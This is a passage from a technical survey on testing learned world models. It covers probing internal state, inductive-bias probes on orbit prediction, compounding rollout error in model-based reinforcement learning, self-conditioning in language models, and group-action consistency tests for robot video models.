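Yang then fitted a map for each action $a$,

$$A_a(h) = W_a h + b_a,$$

where $h$ is the activation before the action. The fit used some containers and the test used others. If $h'$ is the true activation after the action, the error is

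$$\frac{\lVert A_a(h) - h' \rVert}{\lVert h' - h \rVert},$$

so leaving the activation unchanged gives an error of 1. At layer 28, the average error for a single action was 0.519. When Yang applied the maps for two actions in turn, it rose to 0.811. A single map fitted directly to the pair of actions had an error of only 0.443, so a simple map could predict the result much better, but chaining the separate maps did not produce it. Refitting on more examples reduced the one-step error to 0.474 and left the two-step error at 0.798.

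A test this strict might fail on any model, so Yang also tried it on artificial activations with known operations for shuffling five objects, and it recovered those operations almost exactly. A weaker test that only checks whether applying the maps in the correct order gives a smaller error than applying them in reverse can mislead. Qwen passed that check for all ten pairs of actions, even though the predicted activations were far from the true ones.

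The result covers only one model, the final token of each prompt, four layers and one simple type of map. Composition is also unusually easy in the container world, because filling a container with blue erases the effect of filling it with red earlier. Applying only the second map gave an error of 0.685, lower than applying both. The model may use nonlinear operations or spread the state over several tokens. If it combines actions before applying them to a state, as in the associative method, it may not have the intermediate state that the test relies on.

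### How a model extends what it has learned

Another way to test for a state is to train the model further and see how it generalises. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this with an inductive bias probe, which, unlike an ordinary probe, doesn't read the activations. In the corridor, the tester assigns each room a random label, 0 or 1, and trains the model on 100 histories, each paired with the label of the room it ends in. A model that organises histories by room should then give the same label to other histories that end in the same room. The tester repeats this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the original model each time.

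If $\phi(x)$ is the state after history $x$, and $\hat{m}_D$ is the model after training on dataset $D$, the two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = P(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')).$$

The first metric measures whether the model treats inputs that share a state alike, and the second measures whether it treats inputs in different states differently. They resemble the compression and distinction metrics, respectively. The researchers rescale both so that an uninformative model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

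One of their worlds is the five-room corridor with an extra move for staying put. A transformer's top-ranked move was always legal, but the transformer scored only 0.483 for respecting states and 0.677 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a memory after every move, scored 0.782 and 0.921. The transformer confused rooms with the same legal moves, such as 2 and 3, more often than rooms with different legal moves.

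The Othello networks behaved similarly. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to output the board, they often predicted a wrong board that still had exactly the right legal moves. A network can therefore rely on an internal board for the task it was trained on without making full use of it for a new task.

The scores depend partly on the amount of extra training. With 10 examples, the Othello transformer scored 0.862 for respecting states and 0.363 for distinguishing them. With 500, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. Comparing models under the same conditions is safer than treating either score as a fixed property of a network.

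### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

The best-known use of this method is in astronomy. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in unseen orbits. Its rollouts were also accurate, with a mean squared error after 100 steps of about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

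The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. In the first test, the model saw the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and predicted the rest poorly. In the second, it learned from about 10,000 simulated systems, and a program searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that looked up the most similar cases by their true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

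An accurate trajectory therefore does not show that a model has learned the law behind it. The researchers generated each orbit from Kepler's equation and ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. A model can extend such an orbit by fitting an ellipse and working out how fast the planet moves along it, as Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits are elliptical. Longer rollouts of these orbits would not distinguish this method from applying the law, because both predict the same path.

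One reasonable objection to the force test is that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the model had little chance of inferring it, while the comparison method received it directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by revealing the force at two points on every test orbit. In the first test, they also scaled the forces within each orbit, which removes the effect of mass, but the predictions were still poor. A separate model trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses gave another wrong law.

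Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, object that the encoding of positions put the model at a disadvantage. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, a linear probe of the token representations recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit, and points on a circle came out as four blurred clouds. Without a good map of space, a model can hardly compute distances, let alone forces. But the model may have stored a better map in a form that a linear probe cannot read, and its accurate orbits suggest that precise positions were available somewhere in the network.

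Liu and colleagues then trained new models on continuous coordinates and varied how much of the orbit each could see. With the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With the last two positions, the result reversed, and the $R^2$ for the force was about 0.999. The equation of motion suggests why. For a short time step $\Delta t$ and a sun of mass $M$,

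$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec{r}_t}{\lVert \vec{r}_t \rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

Two positions are enough to extend the path in a straight line, and the last term, which comes from the force, makes the path curve. A model that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit the whole curve instead.

So a transformer can represent the force, and the failure in the original study was not inevitable. But Liu and colleagues used only linear probes and did not edit the activations, so they have not shown that either model uses the quantities they found. Their orbits were also simpler, with the same central mass throughout.

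The models given more of the orbit had lower error in long rollouts, although they represented the force less accurately. Choosing a model by its rollouts on these data would therefore favour the one that resembles Kepler's method. The difference would matter if a passing star disturbed a planet. The old ellipse would no longer predict the planet's path, but a model that computed forces could in principle include the star's pull.

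## How errors grow over a long rollout

The orbit models were still accurate after 100 steps, but rollouts of many other systems become useless much sooner. Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent uses a learned model of its environment to plan or learn, ran into this problem early and call it compounding error. Whether an early mistake fades, persists or grows depends on the environment as well as the model.

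### A bound on the error

In a deterministic world whose states are lists of numbers, let $T(s, a)$ be the true next state and $M(s, a)$ the model's prediction. The rollout and the real environment start in the same state and receive the same actions. The error after $h$ steps is the distance $e(h) = \lVert \hat{s}_h - s_h \rVert$ between the predicted state $\hat{s}_h$ and the true state $s_h$.

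The model's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\lVert M(x, a) - M(y, a) \rVert \leq L\,\lVert x - y \rVert$$

for all states $x$ and $y$ and every action $a$. In other words, one step of the model multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$.

Suppose the next-step error is never more than $\varepsilon$. Comparing both the rollout and the real environment with $M(s_h, a_h)$, the model's prediction from the true state, gives

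$$e(h+1) \leq \lVert M(\hat{s}_h, a_h) - M(s_h, a_h) \rVert + \lVert M(s_h, a_h) - T(s_h, a_h) \rVert \leq L\,e(h) + \varepsilon.$$

The first term is the old error carried forward, and the second is the new error. Since $e(0) = 0$, applying this $H$ times gives

$$e(H) \leq \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $\varepsilon H$ when $L = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound takes these values:

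| Horizon | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

A next-step test would give all three models the same score, and even a ten-step rollout might show little difference between them. The benefit of reducing $\varepsilon$ also depends on $L$. When $L = 1$, halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of steps the bound takes to reach a given size, but when $L = 1.1$ and that number is already large, halving $\varepsilon$ adds only about seven steps.

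In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove a version of the bound that also covers random transitions. In their version, $L$ can be the model's constant or the real environment's, whichever is smaller. The bound is tight for linear deterministic models, so it can't be improved without further assumptions.

Reducing the model's constant $L$ can increase its next-step error. For example, a model that always predicts the same state has $L = 0$, so its errors never accumulate, but its next-step error is large from the start. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the choice of this constant as a trade-off.

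### When each step is right or wrong

In a board game or a text environment, states may have no useful distance between them, so testers count correct steps. If each step is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the rollout, the probability that a rollout of $H$ steps succeeds is $p^H$. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step rollout succeeds with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

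*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* turns this formula round to find the horizon at which success falls to a chosen rate $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a success rate of 50%, the horizon is 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 at $p = 0.999$. Raising per-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points thus makes the horizon ten times longer, so scores on short tasks can understate progress.

Errors are rarely independent, though, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a model never errs in half of all test cases and has 98% accuracy per step in the other half. Its average accuracy is 99%, but it completes about 57% of 100-step rollouts without an error, rather than the 37% the formula predicts, because all its errors occur in half of the cases.

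Some mistakes also disappear later in the rollout. In the version of the corridor where a blocked move leaves the walker in place, a model may put the walker in room 2 instead of room 3. After RRR, both the real and the predicted walker are in room 5. In other systems, one mistake makes the next more likely, so the formula overestimates how many later steps will be right. A tester has to measure a rollout to find out which effect is stronger.

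### Inputs the model never saw in training

Errors in a rollout are dependent mainly because the model trains on real states but then takes its own predictions as input, and these may be impossible states. For example, a model that represents the walker's position as a number might predict room 3.4. No training example starts there, so the training data doesn't determine what the model will predict next.

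Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, call such states "fake" inputs. They credit Talvitie (2014) and Venkatraman and colleagues (2015) with an early remedy called hallucination, which adds the model's own predictions to the training inputs while keeping the true next states as targets. The model can then learn to move from a wrong state back towards the true trajectory.

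This shift also limits what a tester can do with the error bound, because the bound depends on how the model behaves on inputs that a next-step test never supplies. The derivation above uses the next-step error only at true states, which an ordinary test can estimate, but it also uses the model's Lipschitz constant, which covers predicted states too. The alternative is to compare the true and predicted next states with $T(\hat{s}_h, a_h)$, the real outcome from the predicted state. This replaces the model's Lipschitz constant with the environment's, but $\varepsilon$ must then cover the model's errors on its own predicted states.

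The effect can be severe in robot video. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) studies Ctrl-World, the robot video model that PiL-World outperformed in closed-loop tests. Ctrl-World predicts five frames at a time from a history of six, and it was originally trained only on histories of real frames. In a rollout, its own slightly faulty frames enter the history, and a bowl can turn into a shapeless blob within seconds. More training of the same kind does not teach the model to handle faulty frames, because the training data contain none.

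### Which systems are hard to predict

To find out what makes errors grow, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks on an artificial system whose properties they could vary one at a time. Its state has three numbers and evolves as

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \omega_t,$$

where $a_t$ is a random action and $\omega_t$ is noise. All three eigenvalues of the matrix $A$ have the same value, $\rho$. If $|\rho| < 1$, the system is stable and the effect of a disturbance eventually dies out. If $|\rho| > 1$, disturbances grow.

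This property mattered most. For stable systems, the prediction error rose briefly and then levelled off, and systems with $\rho$ below 0.25 all had similar errors. Predictions became much worse as $\rho$ approached 1, and beyond 1 they diverged so fast that the researchers could not plot them.

The other properties mostly affected the level of the error rather than its rate of growth:

- **Noise:** More noise lowered the best accuracy a model could reach but did not make its rollouts diverge faster.
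- **Unpredictable effects of actions:** The researchers drew a new matrix $B$ for every trajectory, so the model could not know what an action would do. Removing the actions' influence reduced the error by a factor of about 100.
- **Number of dimensions:** Going from 3 dimensions to as many as 81 made errors grow rapidly at first, but mainly because the larger matrices amplified disturbances more. When the researchers limited this amplification, errors started higher but did not grow faster.
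- **Type of model:** Ensembles, probabilistic networks and models that predict the change in state each helped on some simulated robots. No ranking of models held across all of them.

The Lipschitz bound can be far too pessimistic about a stable system, because it assumes the worst amplification at every step. For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With Euclidean distance, its Lipschitz constant is about 1.21, so the bound grows without limit. But an initial error of $(0, 1)$ becomes $(1, 0.5)$, then $(1, 0.25)$, then $(0.75, 0.125)$. The error grows in the first step, then shrinks towards zero because the eigenvalue is 0.5.

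Lambert and colleagues conclude that a system's dynamics often affect rollout error more than the choice of model does. Comparing rollout errors from two different environments therefore reveals little about which model is better. The errors did level off, but usually when the predictions were already useless for control.

### How to plot error against horizon

A curve of error against horizon is much more informative than a single average, but the state variables need a common scale. A robot's state may combine metres, radians and metres per second, and the variable with the largest numbers will dominate a raw squared error. Lambert and colleagues rescale every variable to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. They also plot the median error with the 65th and 95th percentiles, which keeps a few runaway rollouts visible without letting them dominate the curve.

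Another option is to divide the error by the natural variation in the data. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, use the score

$$R^2(h) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_{i,t+h} - \hat{s}_{i,t+h})^2}{\sum_i (s_{i,t+h} - \bar{s}_{t+h})^2},$$

computed for each state variable and then averaged. Here $i$ runs over the test sequences and $\bar{s}_{t+h}$ is the mean of the true states. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than predicting the mean every time.

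Simple baselines belong on the same plot, because a low error curve may only mean that the system doesn't move much. Lambert and colleagues included a linear model and one that always predicts zero. On the artificial system, both did about as well as the neural networks over long horizons, although a model that always predicts zero is useless for choosing actions. For slow systems, predicting no change is also a strong baseline.

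Plotting error against seconds instead of steps makes models with different control frequencies comparable. When Lambert and colleagues predicted the flight of a quadrotor, 50 steps covered more time in the data with the lower control frequency. If the curve levels off, the tester should check whether the error has reached the typical distance between two unrelated states, beyond which it has little room to grow.

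#### Worlds with chance

When the environment is random, comparing one predicted future with one real future can penalise a correct model. Suppose a walker moves one step left or right at random. After $h$ moves, the squared distance between the real walker and an independent sample from a perfect model averages $2h$. A model that always predicts the starting point has an average squared error of only $h$, so it scores better even though its dynamics are wrong.

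A fair test compares distributions, which requires many samples from the model and, where possible, many real runs from the same start. The choice of distance matters here too. Asadi and colleagues consider a world that randomly adds or subtracts $c_1$ and a model that randomly adds or subtracts $c_2$. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ differ even slightly, the two distributions from a known position have no outcome in common. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure based on probability ratios, is then infinite and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, no matter how close the outcomes are.

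The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it equals $|c_1 - c_2|$, so it grows as $c_1$ and $c_2$ move farther apart. The general form of the error bound uses the Wasserstein distance for this reason.

#### Chaotic worlds

In a chaotic world, tiny differences grow exponentially even though nothing in it is random. A simple example is a point on a circle whose angle doubles at every step. Suppose a model has the rule exactly right but starts with an error of one ten-billionth of a turn. After 32 steps the error is 0.43 of a turn, close to the maximum of half a turn. A starting position ten times more precise would delay this by only three or four steps.

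A long rollout that misses the true path is weak evidence against a model of a chaotic system. A tester with a simulator can start two runs of the real system a tiny distance apart and plot the gap between them. If the model's error grows no faster than that gap, the divergence may come from the system itself. At longer horizons, the tester can still compare statistics, such as how often the real and predicted paths visit each region. A model that matches those statistics may still be useless for predicting where the system will be at a given moment.

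### Shorter rollouts

The simplest remedy is to stop the rollout before the errors become large. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization, which uses branched rollouts. Each rollout starts from a state the agent really visited and runs the model forward for $k$ steps, instead of simulating a whole task from its beginning. The policy then trains on the results. Because the method branches from many real states, it still produces plenty of data.

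The researchers bound how much lower the policy's real return can be than its return in the model. The return is the total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma < 1$. If $\varepsilon_m$ is the one-step model error and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward, model error contributes

$$\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}\varepsilon_m}{(1-\gamma)^2} \quad \text{for full rollouts, and} \quad \frac{2k r_{\max}\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for branched rollouts.}$$

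With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $r_{\max}\varepsilon_m$ is 19,800 for full rollouts and 200 for one-step branches. Both bounds have further terms for the change in policy since the agent collected its data. Choosing $k$ by the first version of the branched bound would still give $k = 0$, which means not using the model at all. The argument for longer branches relies on measurements showing that models trained on more data were more accurate under a changed policy than the theory assumed.

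In practice, very short branches worked well. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule increased $k$ from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping $k$ at 1 gave much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but the policy learned better from shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the method performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learning algorithm without a model did after 3 million.

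These results make the model more useful without making its long rollouts more accurate. When Janner and colleagues replayed a 450-step hopping sequence in the model 1,000 times, the predictions spread out and the regular hopping motion gradually disappeared.

Branches can also be too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that in the extreme case, with no future steps, the agent optimises only its immediate reward. A fixed length may be too short in some states and too long in others, so *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the rollouts to an estimate of where the model is reliable.

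### Predicting several steps at once

A model can also avoid fake inputs by never using its own predictions as inputs. The multi-step model that Asadi and colleagues proposed in 2019 consists of $H$ separate functions. The function for horizon $h$ takes the true starting state and all $h$ actions, and directly predicts the state after the last of them:

$$\hat{s}_{t+h} = \hat{T}_h(s_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+h-1}).$$

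During a rollout, the policy still uses each predicted state to choose the next action, but every prediction starts again from $s_t$.

The researchers bound the effect of prediction errors on the estimated total reward. The main term of the bound grows as $H(H-1)/2$ for a one-step model, because an early error can affect all later rewards, but only as $H-1$ for the multi-step model. For a horizon of 8, the factors are 28 and 7. This advantage depends on the direct predictions not becoming much harder to learn as $h$ increases. A second term, which reflects the growing number of possible action sequences, is the same for both models.

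The experiments used horizons of up to 8 on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft. Over 100 runs, agents with the multi-step model did as well as or better than those with the one-step model. At longer horizons, the multi-step model's predictions were more accurate than the one-step model's, and its total running time was less than double.

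However, this design removes a constraint that is useful when testing a world model. A one-step model must predict steps 1 to 7 before it can predict step 8. With a separate function for each step, the predicted state for step 8 can be accurate but incompatible with the one for step 7, because nothing in the design forces them to agree.

### Training through several steps

A multi-step loss keeps the ordinary one-step model but scores its rollouts during training. Benechehab and colleagues use a weighted sum,

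$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j \lVert s_{t+j} - \hat{s}_{t+j} \rVert^2,$$

in which each $\hat{s}_{t+j}$ comes from applying the model $j$ times. Hallucination treats the predicted inputs as fixed data. Here, the training algorithm also works out how a change to the model would alter every intermediate prediction.

An example shows why this can help when measurements are noisy. Suppose the true rule is $s_{t+1} = \theta s_t$, with $\theta$ positive, and each measurement $o$ has random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The one-step estimate is $\hat{\theta} = o_{t+1}/s_t$, with variance $\sigma^2/s_t^2$. The two-step estimate is $\hat{\theta} = \sqrt{o_{t+2}/s_t}$, with variance of about $\sigma^2/(4\theta^2 s_t^2)$ when the noise is small. This is lower than the one-step variance when $\theta$ is greater than 0.5. However, the two-step estimate can be biased, so a mixture of both losses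 often works best.

The researchers then trained neural networks on eight datasets from three simulated control tasks, with losses covering up to 10 steps. With noisy observations, the multi-step loss clearly improved the average $R^2$ over 50 steps on most of the datasets. The best loss weights were usually smaller for distant steps, whose errors can be exponentially larger and would otherwise dominate the loss.

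Benechehab and colleagues also trained policies with these models on one dataset, but the gains were small. Without noise, losses over two and four steps gave slightly higher returns. With noise, the models chosen for their prediction scores gave no improvement, and even weights tuned directly for return helped only marginally.

#### Predicting several tokens

Multi-token prediction applies a similar idea to sequence models. During training, the network predicts several future tokens from the same internal state, but it still generates one token at a time. The method only slightly improved the taxi models' compression scores, and Zhong and colleagues found a similarly small effect on detours. With random detours at 1% of turns, 69.2% of rides were valid after ordinary training, 71.6% after eight-token training, and 73.3% with the best variant. That variant also trains the model to predict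 the internal states it will reach on the true route.

If roughly 68% of rides have no detour, as estimated earlier, even the best variant completed only about one in six of the rides with a detour. It also became worse at telling different states apart, with distinction precision falling from 0.357 to 0.285.

Zhong and colleagues explain how training a model to predict further ahead can make its next-step predictions worse. Suppose a model is trained on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. It can predict E two steps after A by going through either C or D, because both lead to E. In a small linear model, two-token training therefore strengthened the link from A to D, although no training route contained it.

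The same thing happened, to a lesser extent, in transformers trained on random 100-node graphs. The total probability of legal next moves fell from 99.5% with ordinary training to 98.5% with four-token training, and the extra training on internal states raised it to 99.0%. If the model sampled its moves and errors were independent, the chance of 20 legal moves in a row would fall from about 90% to 74%. Always choosing the top move would avoid many of these errors. Still, the result shows that a training method can make a model's internal states more alike after equivalent histories while making its moves less reliable.

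### Training on the model's own rollouts

Bardhan and colleagues attack the shift of inputs directly, by further training Ctrl-World on histories that it generated itself. Each training step has four stages:

1. Starting from a real observation, the model generates between zero and nine clips in a row, using its own frames as history.
2. From the resulting history, it generates 16 alternative continuations.
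3. A program compares each continuation with the recorded video from three cameras, using three measures of visual similarity.
4. The training algorithm makes the better continuations more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Varying the number of initial clips exposes the model to both slightly and severely damaged histories. The method trains the world model itself by reinforcement learning, with similarity to the real video as the reward.

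The researchers tested the new model on 14-clip rollouts of about 11 seconds, using recorded actions from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. On LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where lower is better, the average fell from 0.081 to 0.070 for the external cameras and from 0.310 to 0.277 for the camera on the robot's wrist. The new model beat the original on about 98% of the test videos.

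The reward used the same three measures that the researchers reported, including LPIPS, so some improvement was to be expected. Two other checks make the result more convincing. The gains remained when the researchers scored only the pixels showing the objects or the robot, so a better background can't be the whole explanation. People shown pairs of videos next to the real recording preferred the new model's video in 174 of 217 comparisons.

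Most of this improvement probably comes from training the model on its own faulty histories, rather than from reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained a version on its own histories with an ordinary loss that pulled its predictions towards the true frames. In ten-clip rollouts, the wrist-camera LPIPS was 0.338 for both versions, and the external-camera score was 0.116 with reinforcement learning and 0.119 without. Neither method stops the drift, and Bardhan and colleagues report that quality still declines as the rollout gets longer.

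### Mistakes in a language model's context

Language models have a version of this problem, in which mistakes in their context make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* isolates this effect with a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and the only state is the total.

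The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69. Part of the gap may exist because the first turn is easier. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number.

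Accuracy also declined from turn to turn. A wrong total persists in every later answer, but the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The decline therefore cannot come from counting the same error repeatedly. In terms of the error bound, addition has $L = 1$, and the rate of new errors, $\varepsilon$, increases.

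This could happen because the longer conversation makes the task harder, or because the model imitates its own earlier mistakes, which the researchers call self-conditioning. To separate the two causes, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The conversation was equally long in every case, so any difference in accuracy had to come from its content.

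Both causes were real. Even with a completely correct history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell for all of these models, including the largest. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the way that best fits it, so they are likely to add another wrong sum to a text full of them.

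However, self-conditioning cannot explain the first mistake, because the history is correct until then. It therefore does not affect the horizon, which the study defines as the number of turns a model completes without any error. It affects later turns, which matter in tasks where an agent could still recover.

#### What reduces self-conditioning

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to those answers. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning trained the models to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation. Removing the reasoning of earlier turns from the context may also have helped.

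Removing old turns from the context helped models that didn't reason. This worked because the latest total contained everything needed for the next turn, but it would fail in a task where older details still matter. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, because the checks used up the context and contained mistakes. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only a little.

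Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy or better, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so these 2025 figures don't show current limits.

Some evidence suggests that the same pattern occurs in more realistic tasks. The researchers searched annotated failures of language-model agents for cases where an agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They estimate that this describes about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (a household game), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants). These estimates depend on judgement, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know a better approach.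 Replacing the history, as in the addition task, is a much stronger test because it changes only the earlier mistakes.

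## Composing, reversing and repeating actions

To measure how fast errors grow, a tester needs the true future, from a recording or a simulator. Other tests don't need it, because the way actions combine determines how certain rollouts must relate to each other. A robot that drives a metre forward and then a metre back should end with the same view it started with, whatever that view was.

### Three rules in the corridor

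Take the version of the corridor in which a blocked move leaves the walker in place, and add a move W for waiting.

| Rule | Starting in room 3 | Starting in room 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing changes nothing | W ends in room 3 | W ends in room 5 |
| An action and its inverse cancel | RL ends in room 3 | RL ends in room 4 |
| Routes with the same net effect end in the same state | RRL and LRR both end in room 4 | RRL ends in room 4, LRR in room 5 |

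All three rules hold in the middle of the corridor, but two of them fail at the wall, so a tester who applied them everywhere would penalize a correct model. In the original corridor, where blocked moves are illegal, the rules apply only to sequences that are legal from the starting room.

In the faulty model from earlier, R doesn't move a walker in room 3, so RL from room 3 ends in room 2, which breaks the inverse rule. But a perfect model of a corridor with a one-way door between rooms 3 and 4 would also break the rule. The tester can count the violation as an error only if they know the corridor has no such door. These tests therefore require some knowledge of the world, even though they don't require a recorded future.

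Some actions have no inverse. For example, a robot arm can't restore a broken egg. The tester then can't use the inverse rule, but may still know which sequences of actions are equivalent. In the corridor with blocked moves, RL doesn't always cancel, yet RLR has the same effect as R from every room, including room 5. A test of these equivalences resembles the compression test, except that the tester uses the rules of the actions, rather than a map, to determine that two histories lead to the same state.

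### Movements as a group

In *World Models as Group Actions*, Wang and colleagues take these rules from algebra. In a group, any two actions combine into a single action, one action does nothing, and every action has an inverse. Let $a_1 \circ a_2$ be the single action equivalent to $a_1$ followed by $a_2$, let $e$ be the action that does nothing, and let $a^{-1}$ be the inverse of $a$. A model $f$ that predicts the next state from a state and an action should satisfy

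$$f(f(s, a_1), a_2) = f(s, a_1 \circ a_2), \qquad f(s, e) = s, \qquad f(f(s, a), a^{-1}) = s.$$

The inverse condition follows from the other two, because $f(f(s,a), a^{-1}) = f(s, a \circ a^{-1}) = f(s, e) = s$. The researchers test it separately because a failure to return is easy to see in a video. Applying the composition condition repeatedly shows that a sequence of actions of any length must end in the same state as the single action it adds up to.

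For a robot on flat ground, an action consists of a rotation $R$ and a displacement $p$, and two actions combine as

$$(R_1, p_1) \circ (R_2, p_2) = (R_1R_2,\; p_1 + R_1p_2).$$

The first rotation also turns the second displacement, since the robot is already facing a new direction. The order of movements therefore matters.

A video model produces images, not positions. Wang and colleagues recover the positions with DROID-SLAM, a program that estimates a camera's path from its video. They measure the gap between two recovered states as the distance between the positions plus a weighted difference in orientation. Their consistency metric is the average of three errors:

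- **Identity:** The tester inserts pauses into the action sequence and measures how far the camera drifts during them.
- **Inverse:** The model carries out a short series of movements, then the same movements negated and in reverse order. The error is the remaining distance from the start.
- **Composition:** The tester adds up the movements in a window of two, four or six steps, redistributes the total at random over the same number of steps, and compares the two end points.

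The robustness metric relies on a simpler expectation, that the same actions from the same start should produce the same motion. The model generates $N$ rollouts of $T$ frames, and the error is the average distance between pairs:

$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(s_t^{(i)}, s_t^{(j)}\big).$$

Each test case used five rollouts. The metric is appropriate here because the robot's path should be nearly deterministic even when details of the scene are uncertain. It would wrongly penalise a correct model of a robot whose wheels slip at random.

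### What the navigation model got wrong

The main model tested was NWM, which has about a billion parameters and predicts the view from a moving robot's camera. The table shows its errors on RECON, a dataset of outdoor robot driving, before and after further training that penalised violations of the three rules. For the last two rows, the recovered paths were not first aligned to remove overall drift.

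| Error (lower is better) | Original | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2.10 | 1.95 | 7% |
| Inverse | 2.29 | 1.95 | 15% |
| Composition | 0.79 | 0.60 | 24% |
| Average of the three | 1.73 | 1.50 | 13% |
| Spread of repeated rollouts, 16 frames | 0.65 | 0.49 | 25% |
| Spread of repeated rollouts, 64 frames | 1.52 | 1.28 | 16% |

The scores combine distance and angle, so they are not in metres, but the rows can be compared with one another. The original model's drift during a pause was almost as large as its error after driving out and back, though its videos still looked plausible. Across three datasets and two models, the training lowered the average error by only 11% to 15%.

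The penalty covered the same three rules as the consistency metric, so gains on other measures are better evidence than gains on that metric. The predicted frames came slightly closer to the real video, with LPIPS falling from 0.386 to 0.364. Further training without the penalty reduced the 64-frame spread only from 1.52 to 1.47. Applying the penalty to predictions made from the true history reduced it to 1.43, and applying it to the model's own rollouts reduced it to 1.28. This fits the earlier evidence that models benefit from training on their own predictions.

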